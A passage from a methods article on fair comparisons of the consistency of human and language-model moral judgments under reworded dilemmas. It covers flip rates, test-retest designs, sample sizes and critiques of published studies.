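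One description was of a person who campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. People rated it 2.6 on average. When "wrongfully" became "rightfully", their average fell to −1.35, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 3.86 to 3.81. Another description was of someone closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour could get in. When "neighbour" became "mosquito", people's average rating rose from −2.36 to 1.22, but GPT-4o mini still rated the act −3.28.

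Over all 30 pairs, the average rating moved by 2.20 points for people and 0.42 for GPT-4o mini. If a researcher mistook these pairs for two framings of the same question, the model would look about five times as consistent as people. Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise from similar strings of words rather than from similar meanings. Their results for GPT-4o mini fit that explanation, since its ratings of the original and reworded descriptions had a correlation of 0.99.

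But some rewordings have no obvious right answer. People's ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93 on the nine-point scale, so many people disagreed. The ratings from Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's answers in psychology experiments, moved by more than a point on average. The other two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, are now old, so newer models may not make the same mistakes.

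### When the model recognises the experiment

Two versions may convey the same facts but also reveal that they come from a famous experiment. A model may then reproduce the result it has learned to associate with that experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* describes a test of this possibility with gpt-oss-120B. The system prompt either named the psychological effect under study or presented the question as a routine task. The question used either the disease problem or an invented scenario about a logistics failure with the same structure. The table shows the group gap for the sure option, as a proportion, when the model had no assigned personality.

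| | Disease problem | Invented scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Effect not named | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Effect named | 0.619 | 0.787 |

The model almost always chose the sure option under both wordings when the prompt did not name the framing effect. When the prompt named it, the model chose the sure option in the disease problem 99.4% of the time under the gain wording and 37.5% of the time under the loss wording. A researcher who used only the prompt that named the effect would conclude that this model's framing effect was larger than the human baseline of about 0.50.

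The effect was larger for the invented scenario than for the disease problem, the opposite of what we would expect if the model had simply memorised the published percentages. But the model may have learned that people in framing experiments choose differently under the two wordings, and applied that pattern to new material. The name of the effect might also have worked as an instruction to produce it. The paper proposes giving the model a wrong name for the effect to help separate these explanations, but does not report that test.

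This part of the experiment used one model and only one scenario of each kind, so it can't show that framing effects in models generally depend on the name. Zhang and colleagues never mentioned framing in their prompts, yet all seven of their models changed some recommendations. The experiment still gives researchers a reason to be careful about unblinding. Gui and Toubia described the random prices in their prompt without naming a bias, but a prompt that explained a framing experiment could easily create the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

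### A procedure for checking the pairs

Researchers can check each pair of versions before testing people or models. They should begin by listing the facts that both versions must convey and explaining why the remaining difference should not affect the answer. This makes it easier to notice when a rewrite has changed a fact, for example by describing an ex as a current partner.

At least two independent raters, who don't know the hypothesis or the results, should then compare the versions. They should answer separate questions about whether the facts are the same and whether either version suggests something the other does not, for example about what is usual, what someone intended or what the speaker wants to hear. Asking only whether the core conflict is the same makes it too easy for a pair to pass. Researchers should also report how often the raters flagged the same pairs, since overall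 agreement can be high simply because most pairs look acceptable.

Raters who see both versions together may overlook inferences that people make when they see only one. Another group should therefore read one version each and answer questions about unstated details, such as how serious the harm was, whether it was deliberate and whether it had happened before. If the answers differ between versions, the researcher should rewrite the pair.

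The model can answer the same questions in fresh contexts, much as GPT-4o mini filled in the missing prices. Researchers should ask these questions separately from the moral judgment so that the questions don't draw attention to the details. A difference in the model's answers is a reason to look more closely, but doesn't prove that the detail affected its verdict. If researchers add the missing detail to both versions, testing the pair with and without it can help show whether the detail dominates the judgment.

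Each type of frame also needs several new scenarios alongside any famous one. The new scenarios should keep the famous one's structure but change the people, setting and numbers, and the prompts should not name the effect. If the framing effect appears only in the famous scenario, the model's recall of that scenario is a likely explanation. Recent material can also help. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from January to March 2025 to reduce the chance that their models had seen them in training, and tests of newer models would need later posts.

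Finally, the test should include control pairs for which it is clear whether the verdict should change. In some pairs, the change should make no difference, as when the weather changes in a dispute about money. In others, a changed fact should reverse the verdict, as with the prisoners. The raters should confirm which kind each pair is without knowing which the researcher intended.

Suppose one model changes its verdict on 2% of the framing pairs but on only 10% of the control pairs, in which a changed fact should reverse the verdict. Another changes its verdict on 12% of the framing pairs and 90% of the control pairs. The first model's stability across framings is weak evidence of consistent moral judgment, because it also misses nine out of ten changes that matter. People can overlook a changed word too, so they should answer the same control pairs.

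## Running a fair comparison step by step

The first step is to state the claim being tested. A researcher with a set of checked pairs can collect several figures from people and several from a model, and the claim determines which two to compare. "The model is less consistent than people" is too vague to test because it could mean any of four things.

| Claim about the model, compared with people | Figure for people | Figure for the model |
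|---|---|---|
| Wording moves its share of yes answers further | Group gap between separate groups | Group gap in fresh contexts |
| Its answers to the two versions differ more often | Flip rate after a delay | Flip rate in fresh contexts |
| Wording, as opposed to chance, changes more of its answers | Excess flip rate after a delay | Excess flip rate in fresh contexts |
| It contradicts an answer it has just given more often | Flip rate within one session | Flip rate with earlier answers visible |

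Before collecting any data, the researcher should write down the claim, the measure and the result that would count against the claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, similarly requires developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion and whether they had registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Registration matters in a consistency study because the same data can support opposite conclusions. A researcher who expects the model and people to be about equal also has to state in advance the largest difference that would count as equal, such as 5 percentage points.

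### Fix the dilemmas

The choice of dilemmas can bias the result. Pairs that became famous because people answered them inconsistently will overstate how inconsistent people usually are, and the same is true for a model if the pairs are ones it answered inconsistently in earlier testing. It is safer to define a pool, such as all the pairs that passed the raters' checks, and draw from it at random. After seeing the results, the researcher shouldn't drop any dilemma for a reason that wasn't in the plan.

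People and the model should also receive the same task. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a way to compare AI systems with people across ten mental abilities, and recommend giving both the same instructions, response format and access to tools. In *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of decisions in which following a rule may conflict with a goal, crowdworkers read the same instructions as the models but chose an action with toggle buttons, while the models wrote structured text. Researchers can check whether such a difference changes the model's answers by giving it a sample of dilemmas in both formats.

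### Test people in two sessions

In the first session, each person answers every dilemma in one frame, chosen at random. About a week later, the same person answers the dilemmas again, half in the same frame as before and half in the other.

The first session is an ordinary between-subject experiment and gives the group gap. In the second, the reworded half gives the flip rate and the unchanged half gives the repeat flip rate. Since the same people supply both rates, the difference between them can't be due to one group being more careful than another.

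Each dilemma can appear in four sequences: A then A, A then B, B then A, or B then B. If 40 dilemmas are split into four blocks of ten, four lists are enough for every block to appear in every sequence.

| | Dilemmas 1–10 | Dilemmas 11–20 | Dilemmas 21–30 | Dilemmas 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
| List 2 | A, B | B, A | B, B | A, A |
| List 3 | B, A | B, B | A, A | A, B |
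| List 4 | B, B | A, A | A, B | B, A |

This arrangement is a Latin square, which List recommends for counterbalancing where feasible. Each person receives one list at random and answers the dilemmas in a random order, so everyone sees 20 dilemmas under each frame in the first session and 20 reworded dilemmas in the second.

Counterbalancing makes carryover easier to detect, though it doesn't remove it. If the first session has no influence on the second, the share who say yes to version B in the second session should be the same whether people saw A or B first. This test is not very sensitive. If people repeat half their earlier answers from memory on a dilemma with a group gap of 8 points, the difference would be only 4 points, so researchers will usually have to pool dilemmas with the same predicted direction to detect it.

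Filler items are unrelated dilemmas that appear among the real ones and make the repetition harder to notice, but they also make the test longer. The median response time for Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first framing problem, without instructions to reflect, was 45 seconds. At that rate, 40 dilemmas and ten fillers take about 38 minutes. If that is too long, the researcher can give each person five dilemmas from each block and recruit twice as many people.

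The delay between tests should be long enough for people to forget their first answers but short enough that their views are unlikely to change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong waited 6 to 8 days, which is a reasonable starting point. List suggests varying the interval in a pilot study. If the repeat flip rate is much lower after three days than after ten, people probably still remember their answers after three.

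Repeating some questions within a session also helps. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study in which people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, repeated six scenarios across sessions and twice within each session. Comparing the two kinds of repeat gives some idea of how much a person's answers vary within a session and how much more they vary over days.

### Dropout, inattention and participants who use AI

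The same kidney study shows how quickly people drop out. Participants were supposed to complete five sessions, with up to three days between them. Of the 404 people who completed at least three, 318 completed at least four and only 132 completed all five.

Two sessions are less demanding, but at Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's rate of loss, a researcher who needs usable answers from 300 people in both sessions still has to recruit about 480. List suggests paying more of the reward at the end. The invitation should mention the second session but not that the dilemmas will be repeated, since people who expect a question again may try to remember their answer.

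Dropout does not affect the group gap, because everyone who starts the first session contributes to it, but the flip and repeat flip rates describe only the people who came back. Researchers should therefore calculate the first-session gap separately for those who returned and those who didn't. If the gap is 8 points among those who returned and 15 among those who didn't, the second session has lost the people most affected by wording.

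Inattention affects the flip rate much more than the excess. Suppose attentive people flip on 20% of reworded dilemmas and 12% of unchanged ones, but a tenth of the sample answers at random and so flips half the time on both. The observed rates rise to 23% and 15.8%, while the excess, the difference between them, falls only from 8 points to 7.2. To find such participants, GAIN included dummy scenarios that told people which option to choose. Researchers should never exclude someone for inconsistency itself, because that removes the behaviour under study.

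Participants who ask a chatbot for their answers cause a different error, because the human baseline then includes a model's answers. If a fifth of participants copied their answers from a model that changes its answer on 18% of reworded questions and 5% of repeated ones, the human excess in the last example would rise from 8 points to 9, closer to the model's 13.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes some precautions for a baseline of 424 people. The researchers disabled copying and pasting but let participants search for information with AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. That rule may suit factual questions, but a study of people's own moral judgments should forbid AI altogether, because answers taken from a chatbot would not be the participants' own.

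Disabling copy and paste doesn't stop participants from photographing the screen. Researchers can record when a participant leaves the survey window and ask at the end whether they used AI, making clear that an honest answer won't affect their pay.

### Add a group that answers both versions in one sitting

The delayed flip rate is weak evidence of whether people contradict an answer they have just given. To measure that, the researcher needs another group that sees both frames of each dilemma in one session. The frames should appear on separate screens, in random order, with several other questions between them. Showing both on one screen would measure joint evaluation instead.

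Each person in this group can answer 20 of the 40 dilemmas, so the session has 40 questions plus fillers and is no longer than the others. Their first answer to each dilemma can also count towards the group gap if they haven't yet seen the other version.

### Run the matching model conditions

In the fresh-context condition, the model answers both versions of each dilemma many times. With 40 dilemmas, 20 runs per version add up to 1,600 queries. These runs give the model's group gap, flip rate and repeat flip rate. The researcher should use single answers at the temperature users normally get, since majority votes and low temperatures change the repeat flip rate.

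In the condition with visible answers, the model goes through the same lists as the people in the single-session group, in the same order and with the same fillers. The model's earlier replies stay in the conversation.

Researchers should decide before testing how to count refusals. If the model answers one version and declines the other, counting the pair as a flip can lead to a different conclusion than discarding it. Reporting the share of such pairs separately lets readers judge the effect of either choice. People should have the same option to decline.

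### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Three hundred people complete both sessions with 40 dilemmas, and 150 others answer both versions in one sitting. The people's group gap averages 8 points across the dilemmas, ignoring direction. After the delay, the two-session group changes 20% of its answers when the wording changes and 12% when it stays the same. The single-session group changes 14% of its answers when the wording changes.

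In fresh contexts, the model changes 18% of its answers when the wording changes and 5% when the wording stays the same. If the model can see its earlier answers, it changes 7% when the wording changes.

| Comparison | Model | People | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-context flips against the group gap | 18% | 8 points | Invalid, because the measures differ |
| Fresh-context flips against same-session flips | 18% | 14% | Unfair to the model, because only the people could remember |
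| Fresh-context flips against delayed flips | 18% | 20% | Near parity |
| Excess flips, fresh contexts against a delay | 13 points | 8 points | Wording has a larger effect on the model |
| Flips with answers visible against same-session flips | 7% | 14% | The model is more consistent |

A careless reader could conclude from the first row that the model is more than twice as inconsistent as people, or from the last row that it is half as inconsistent.

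The third and fourth rows can both be true, though they seem to conflict. People and the model change about the same share of their answers when the wording changes. But people would have changed more than half of those answers even with the same wording, whereas most of the model's changes come from the new wording. The total share of changed answers matters to a patient who wants the same advice however the question is put, while a researcher who wants to know what the wording does needs the excess over the share that would have changed anyway.

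The fourth row is also less certain than it looks, because people may still remember some of the dilemmas after the delay. The 8 points overstate the effect of wording on people if they recognised unchanged dilemmas more easily than reworded ones, and understate it if they remembered both equally well.

Subtracting the model's 5% repeat flip rate from the 7% in the last row would be wrong, because the 5% comes from fresh contexts. To calculate an excess for that row's condition, researchers would have to ask the model the same version twice within one conversation and ask people the same version twice in one sitting.

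The model's own gap is the right comparison for the people's 8-point group gap, and the other figures give a range for it. On any one dilemma, the gap lies between the excess and the flip rate, so the model's average gap is between 13 and 18 points. Wording affects the model more than people by this measure too.

Averages of this kind need a check because chance alone can produce gaps. With 150 people on each version and answers split about evenly, a dilemma will show a gap of 4 or 5 points on average even if wording has no effect. The researcher can repeatedly shuffle the frame labels at random and recalculate the average to see how much of the 8 points chance would produce. The model's gap needs the same check.

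### Analyse people and dilemmas together

A simple first analysis compares how often each person changes their answer when a dilemma is reworded and when it is repeated unchanged. Someone who changes 4 of 20 answers on reworded dilemmas and 2 of 20 on unchanged ones has an excess of 10 percentage points. Researchers can then use a paired test to check whether the average excess is above zero. They can use McNemar's test to check whether the changes on a single dilemma go mostly in one direction.

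In the invented study, the paired test would put the people's excess at 8 points, give or take about 1.3. That estimate is precise only for these 40 dilemmas. Another 40 might produce a different figure, and most readers want to know about moral dilemmas in general.

A mixed-effects model handles both sources of variation. It is a regression with a separate term for each person and each dilemma, because some people change their minds more than others and some dilemmas are harder:

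log odds of a changed answer = baseline + effect of rewording + person + dilemma

The statistical model should also allow the effect of rewording to vary between dilemmas. Otherwise, the confidence interval will be too narrow when a few dilemmas cause most of the effect.

Such a regression measures effects in odds, which can rank people and the model differently than percentage points do. In the example, rewording multiplies the odds of a changed answer by about 1.8 for people and 4.2 for the model, so the model's effect is larger on both scales. But if the model had gone from 1% to 7%, its odds would have risen more than sevenfold, while its excess would have been 6 points, below the people's 8. Because the scales can disagree, the researcher has to choose one in advance.

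This analysis shouldn't treat the model's runs as extra people. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), a study of how people and models reason about the minds of others, used a mixed model with a term for each subject. It had 172 human participants and 566 to 568 "participants" for each language model, though its power calculations required between 10 and 38 per group. Runs are easy to add, and with enough of them, almost any difference between one model and people on a fixed set of questions becomes statistically significant.

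Resampling over dilemmas gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty. The computer draws 40 dilemmas at random from the original 40, allowing repeats and keeping each dilemma's human and model answers together, then recalculates every figure in the comparison. It repeats the whole process several thousand times, and the interval for each figure is the range that contains the middle 95% of its results. A fuller version also resamples people, keeping each person's two sessions together.

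The intervals can be wide. Suppose the model's 13-point excess comes almost entirely from five dilemmas on which it always reverses its answer. Some draws will include those five only once in total and others nine times, so the interval runs from about 3 points to 23. The model's excess is larger than the people's on the dilemmas tested, but this interval gives little reason to expect the same on new ones.

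Similar flip rates call for the same caution. If the difference between the model's and the people's flip rates has a standard deviation of 15 points across dilemmas, the interval for the example's 2-point difference runs from about 7 points in the model's favour to 3 in the people's. Because that interval extends beyond a 5-point margin, researchers using that margin couldn't claim that the two are equal, only that they found no clear difference.

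Burnell and colleagues suggest that results can also be presented as the percentage of people whom an AI system outperforms. For flip rates, this percentage needs adjusting because the measured differences between people are partly due to chance. For example, a person with a true flip rate of 20% who answers 20 reworded dilemmas will change two answers or fewer about a fifth of the time, giving a measured rate of 10% or less. The language model's rate varies much less by chance because it is averaged over many runs. A mixed-effects model can estimate how much people really differ.

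### How many people, and how many dilemmas

For a single dilemma and separate groups, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / d²

In this formula, d is the difference to be detected, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If both shares are near 50% and d is 10 points, n is about 392, or 784 people in total.

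If each person answers both versions, the total depends on the flip rate f:

n = (1.96√f + 0.84√(f − d²))² / d²

| Share of people who flip | People needed for a 10-point shift |
|---|---|
| 15% | about 115 |
| 20% | about 155 |
| 30% | about 233 |
| 50.5% (the two answers are independent) | about 394 |

If a person's answers to the two versions are independent, the within-subject study needs half as many people because each gives two answers. It needs even fewer when people tend to answer both versions the same way, because those who do add no noise to the comparison.

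Carryover can cancel this reduction in sample size. If it halves the shift to 5 points, as it did in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data, and 30% of people still flip, the within-subject study needs about 940 people, more than the 784 needed with separate groups.

Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2014), in *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments*, found similar ratios in simulations based on two field experiments about whether people repay generosity, whose outcomes were less like yes/no answers. With two measurements per person, using separate groups required about four times as many people as a within-subject design, or three times as many when the data were noisier. With six measurements, the ratios rose to about twelve and six, because the extra measurements helped the within-subject design much more.

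Their method also suits the two-session study, for which no short formula exists. The researcher simulates data with the expected flip rates and realistic variation among people and among dilemmas, runs the planned analysis, and repeats both steps many times. The power is the share of runs in which the analysis detects the effect.

Comparing people with a model usually takes more dilemmas, and recruiting more people can't make up for having too few. Suppose the difference between the model's excess and the people's has a standard deviation of 20 points across dilemmas. Detecting an average difference of 5 points with 80% power then takes about (2.8 × 20 / 5)², or 126 dilemmas. Forty dilemmas could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. One person can't be expected to answer 126 dilemmas, but each person can answer a random selection.

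The number of people per scenario still matters. GAIN collected 8,400 human decisions, seven for each of its 1,200 scenarios. That gives a good overall average, but with only seven yes/no answers, the standard error for each scenario can reach 19 percentage points, which is too large to show which scenarios are sensitive to wording.

### Signs that a study has failed

Some results mean that the comparison can't support its claim, however clear the difference looks:

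- People change unchanged dilemmas as often as a coin toss would. They were probably not reading.
- People hardly ever change unchanged dilemmas after the delay, although earlier studies found that they do. They probably remembered their answers or recognised the test.
- People change more answers when the wording stays the same than when it changes, by more than chance allows.
- People or the model fail to change their verdict on control pairs in which a fact has changed.
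- Second-session answers depend on which version people saw in the first.
- The people who returned differ from those who left in their first-session gap.
- The model refuses one version much more often than the other, or the provider updated the model halfway through.
- The verdict reverses when the researcher leaves out two or three dilemmas.

A small human excess is not on this list. If wording barely affects people on well-checked pairs, that is a finding.

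### What to report

Recent guidance covers most of the necessary details, though in separate documents. For the human side, STREAM calls for the number of participants, how researchers recruited and motivated them, how much time they had and took, and what resources they could use. It also calls for the uncertainty in their results and any important difference between the human test and the model's. All of this has to appear in the report itself, even when the baseline comes from another study.

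*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, presents the 14-item GUIDE-LLM checklist. Experts voted on the items in two rounds, 68 in the first and 80 in the second, and the checklist includes those that more than two-thirds supported. The items include the exact model version and date, the settings, the number of runs, the prompts and any processing of the answers afterwards, but none concerns a human comparison group.

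Researchers who can't afford to collect new human data have to explain how the old study differed from their own. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through behavioural experiments, does this for each of its tasks. It takes 24 of its 31 human baselines directly from the original participants' data. For a visual recognition task, it warns that its images are probably easier than the original photographs. People would probably score above the published baseline on these images, so comparing agents with that baseline makes the agents look better than they should. A framing study that reuses data from separate groups, each shown one framing, can compare models with people only on the difference between groups.

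A minimum report of a framing comparison should contain:

- the claim, the measure and the margin for calling two results equal, with the date on which the researcher registered them;
- every dilemma in both versions, how the researcher selected them, and how often raters objected to the same pairs;
- who the people were, how many started and finished, the delay, the payment, and the rules on attention and AI use;
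- the model's version, settings, dates and number of runs, and exactly which earlier questions and answers were in its input;
- for people and the model alike, the share of yes answers under each frame, the flip rate, the repeat flip rate and the excess, with intervals that allow for the choice of dilemmas;
- missing answers and refusals, separately for each frame;
- the individual answers, without names, so that other researchers can calculate a different measure.

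## Judging published claims that models are less consistent than people

Readers usually can't rerun the study behind a claim that models are less consistent than people, but they can find out what the researchers showed each person and each model, and which statistic they compared. From those facts, readers can work out how much of the claim would hold if people and models had taken the same test.

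### A bias towards "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report one of the most extensive comparisons in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In the first of their four studies, 285 people from a representative US sample and several models answered 22 dilemmas. Thirteen dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

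The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems. In the moral dilemmas, they had a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing over acting. This doesn't by itself make them less consistent, because someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it can apply that view to every dilemma without contradiction.

A preference for inaction is also easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no", because "no" is the inactive answer whenever a question asks whether to act. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates how rewording the question separates the two. In its example, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, so "no" means staying on the call. The other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help, so "no" means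 leaving it.

Suppose a model decides to help in 20% of its answers to the first question and 50% to the second. The 30-point difference is its yes-no bias. If the pull towards "no" is equally strong in both versions, averaging the two rates cancels it and gives 35%, which means the model leans towards staying on the call.

Study 2 used rewordings of this kind. Cheung and colleagues recruited 474 people for it (the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gives 490) and again found the stronger omission bias. They also found that most of the models (all but GPT-4o, according to the preprint) tended to answer "no", while people did not. Study 3 repeated the test with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. 404 Media reports that the wording in this study shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers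 by 9.8 to 33.7.

Each of these figures is an average shift between wordings, so comparing them avoids the mistake of comparing a model's flip rate with a difference between groups of people. The models answered the two wordings separately. The abstract and the two press reports don't state whether each person saw one wording of a dilemma or both, which affects how to interpret the 4.6 points.

If each person saw only one wording, neither people nor models could use their answer to the other version, so the difference in design does not explain the result. If each person saw both, memory could have made people look more consistent. Carryover halved the framing effect in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data. If it did the same here, the human effect without carryover would be 9.2 points instead of 4.6. That is close to the least biased model's effect, but the most biased model's effect of 33.7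 points is still more than three times as far from zero. Carryover would have to have removed 86% of the human effect for people to match that model. So the finding that wording moves some models much further than people probably holds in either case.

A claim that models contradict themselves more *often* than people would need other evidence. If people's answers split close to evenly, an average shift of 4.6 points is compatible with any flip rate from 4.6% to 100%. Averaging over hundreds of people can also cancel out opposite biases, so an individual could be as biased as a model. Researchers could check this by randomising the wordings and counting how often each person says "no" across many dilemmas. The cancelling also matters in practice, because someone who asks several friends for advice gets a mixture of biases, while everyone who consults the same model gets the same bias.

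The two wordings also have to be true opposites. Nobody can both leave the call and stay on it, so answering "no" to both roommate questions is a contradiction. But 404 Media describes the Reddit questions as asking whether the narrator is in the wrong for doing something, or for not doing it. If so, a respondent who finds both choices acceptable can answer "no" twice without contradiction. Part of the shift may therefore reflect a tolerant view of both options, but this can't by itself explain why the models shifted further than people, who answered the same questions.

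A result on altruism reported by 404 Media calls for similar caution. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before. These cases differ in more than wording, because walking out of a meeting in progress, unlike staying with a roommate, may break a commitment to other people. The result is therefore better evidence of what affects the models' choices than of how consistent they are.

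There is some evidence that models also lean towards "no" outside moral dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared yes/no questions with neutral ones that offered the options A and B. In English, switching to yes/no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing.

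### What the fine-tuning evidence adds

In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Another had been trained further, or fine-tuned, to work as a chatbot. The third was Centaur, which was trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot version had strong omission and yes-no biases, while the other two did not.

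This comparison includes only models, so differences between human and model tests can't affect it. If testing without memory were enough to produce a lean towards "no", all three versions should have shown it. The result is therefore evidence that the bias is specific to the chatbot version.

The comparison is weaker evidence about why the biases arise. A pretrained model that answers almost at random will show no average shift, because it says "yes" about half the time under any wording. Centaur may simply reproduce people's lack of a bias. The comparison also covers only one family of models, and Cheung and colleagues claim only to have found a likely origin of the biases.

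### When the change gives a reason to answer differently

Papers that find unstable moral judgments in models don't always claim that people do better. Wasson and colleagues found that models changed their rankings when the options swapped places, but they note in a footnote that people show similar reversals. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) measured how much both people and models shift their judgments when a dilemma changes.

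The researchers started with dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the narrator's family. These changes would fail the checks for a framing study, because many people think they owe more to their family than to strangers.

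The design itself is well matched. The 132 people in the survey each saw only one version of each of 20 scenarios, and the 22 models answered each version in a separate session. Sauter and Schirmer calculated how much each type of change to the scenarios raised the share of people and of models' answers choosing the rule-breaking option. Among people, the share rose by 12.2 percentage points when the victims became family, 10.5 when the description became more vivid and 8.3 when the benefits became explicit. Most of the models' shifts were between 5 and 15 points. The models were therefore not obviously more changeable than people, although their averages came from a larger set of scenarios.

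Sauter and Schirmer emphasise a different result, that models and people respond most to different changes. Most models shifted most when the benefits were made explicit, the change that shifted people least. But the ranking of changes for people is uncertain. If all 132 people answered every scenario and were divided evenly among the four versions, about 33 saw each one. The difference between two of the human averages would then have a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the 3.9-point gap between the largest and smallest human shifts could easily be noise.

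Their comparison of individual scenarios is even less certain. With 33 people per version, the standard error of the human shift in one scenario is about 12 points, as large as the average shift itself. This noise lowers any correlation between people's shifts and a model's. For each provider, Sauter and Schirmer report correlations for the model that agreed best with people on the original scenarios. These correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.28 to 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. With 20 scenarios, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. We can't tell from these figures whether a model responds to the wrong details or the survey was too small to reveal which details matter to people.

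The paper also uses the term "flip rate", but it counts a scenario as flipped only when the model's probability of breaking the rule crosses 50%. A change from 10% to 45% doesn't count, though the model would often give two different answers. This rate therefore isn't comparable to the share of people who change their minds.

### Reversals set against averages

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, make the stronger claim that people did not show the systematic shifts in moral judgment that emotions produced in models. They added an emotion to short accounts of what someone had done. For example, the narrator bought a pedigree puppy with joy in one version and with remorse in another. Seven models rated each version separately for moral acceptability, from 1 to 7. Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered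 them. Saim and Jiang report that emotions reversed up to 20% of the models' moral judgments.

The 20% refers to reversals within groups of four claims, not to the share of single verdicts that changed. The test set has 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, arranged in these groups. In one group, the narrator expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner, and each claim gives a different reason: it is their anniversary, it is the narrator's birthday, the boyfriend's brother has died, or the narrator has cheated on him. The first two reasons count as reasonable and the last two as unreasonable. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims and recorded a reversal if a model's average rating was then higher for the unreasonable pair than for the reasonable pair.

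An average shift in ratings does not show how often judgments reverse. A model that raised every rating by a full point would have a large average shift but no reversals, because the reasonable claims would still be rated higher. A respondent who raised the unreasonable claims by a point and lowered the reasonable ones by a point would have no average shift, but could reverse the order in many groups. So the absence of a systematic shift in people does not show that they reverse fewer judgments than models do. To show that, researchers would have to count reversals in people's ratings in the same way.

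The 20% should also be compared with how often the order reverses when the same model rates the original claims twice. People's judgments can reverse without added emotion too, as some did in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest. The claims are also hard test cases, and if a model rates the reasonable and unreasonable ones only slightly apart, a small change in its ratings is enough to reverse their order.

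Only the study's average shifts can be compared with the human result. For everyday situations from Reddit, ratings from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, rose by an average of 1.21 points with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. If people's ratings show no such pattern, that model is more sensitive to stated emotions than people are. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted much less, and Gemini's fell slightly with positive emotions. The headline claim about people and models is therefore much weaker for these two.

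The comparison also depends on whether the annotators saw the neutral and emotional versions together, since the models rated each version alone.

Some of the emotions were also relevant to the judgment. One sentence pattern began with "Out of" and the emotion, which presents the emotion as a motive. Disowning relatives out of fear is different from disowning them out of anger. Remorse was one of the negative emotions, but it raised the models' ratings, perhaps because a person who regrets an act seems less blameworthy.

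### Asking people more than once

The evidence is easier to interpret when people and models judge the same items and researchers use the same statistic for both. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of models that grade text written by other models. They wrote five versions of each set of grading instructions. In one version, for example, the grader had to decide whether a reply was understandable, and in another whether it was clear and easy to comprehend. Ten annotators applied these versions to 650 items. At least three annotators judged each item, and no annotator judged the same item under different instructions back to back.

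Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when all judgments match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. If yes/no answers split evenly, the share of pairs that differ is (1 − kappa) / 2, so kappa can be roughly converted into a flip rate.

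| Judgments compared | Kappa | Pairs that differ, for evenly split yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, reworded instructions | 0.80 | 10% |
| Models, reworded instructions, temperature near 0 | 0.40 | 30% |
| Models, identical instructions, temperature near 0 | 0.89 | 5.5% |
| Models, identical instructions, temperature 0.7 | 0.39 | 30.5% |

The paper's text gives 0.24 for the second row, but its detailed results average 0.40. Some tasks used five- or ten-point scales, so the last column only illustrates the size of the differences.

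At a temperature near zero, the models agreed with themselves almost perfectly until the instructions changed, so the rewording caused most of the disagreement. The excess flip rate in the illustration is 24.5 points. An earlier human study that Subasic and colleagues cite found that rewording reduced kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, equivalent to an excess of 4.5 points on the same assumption. This is good evidence that rewording affected these models more than it affects people.

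The size of the difference is less certain, because testing near temperature zero can exaggerate the effect of wording. At temperature 0.7, a model given the same instructions twice disagreed with itself about as much as a model at a lower temperature did when the instructions were reworded. A user at 0.7 would still find the models less reliable than the annotators, but would need a further test to tell whether the wording was the cause.

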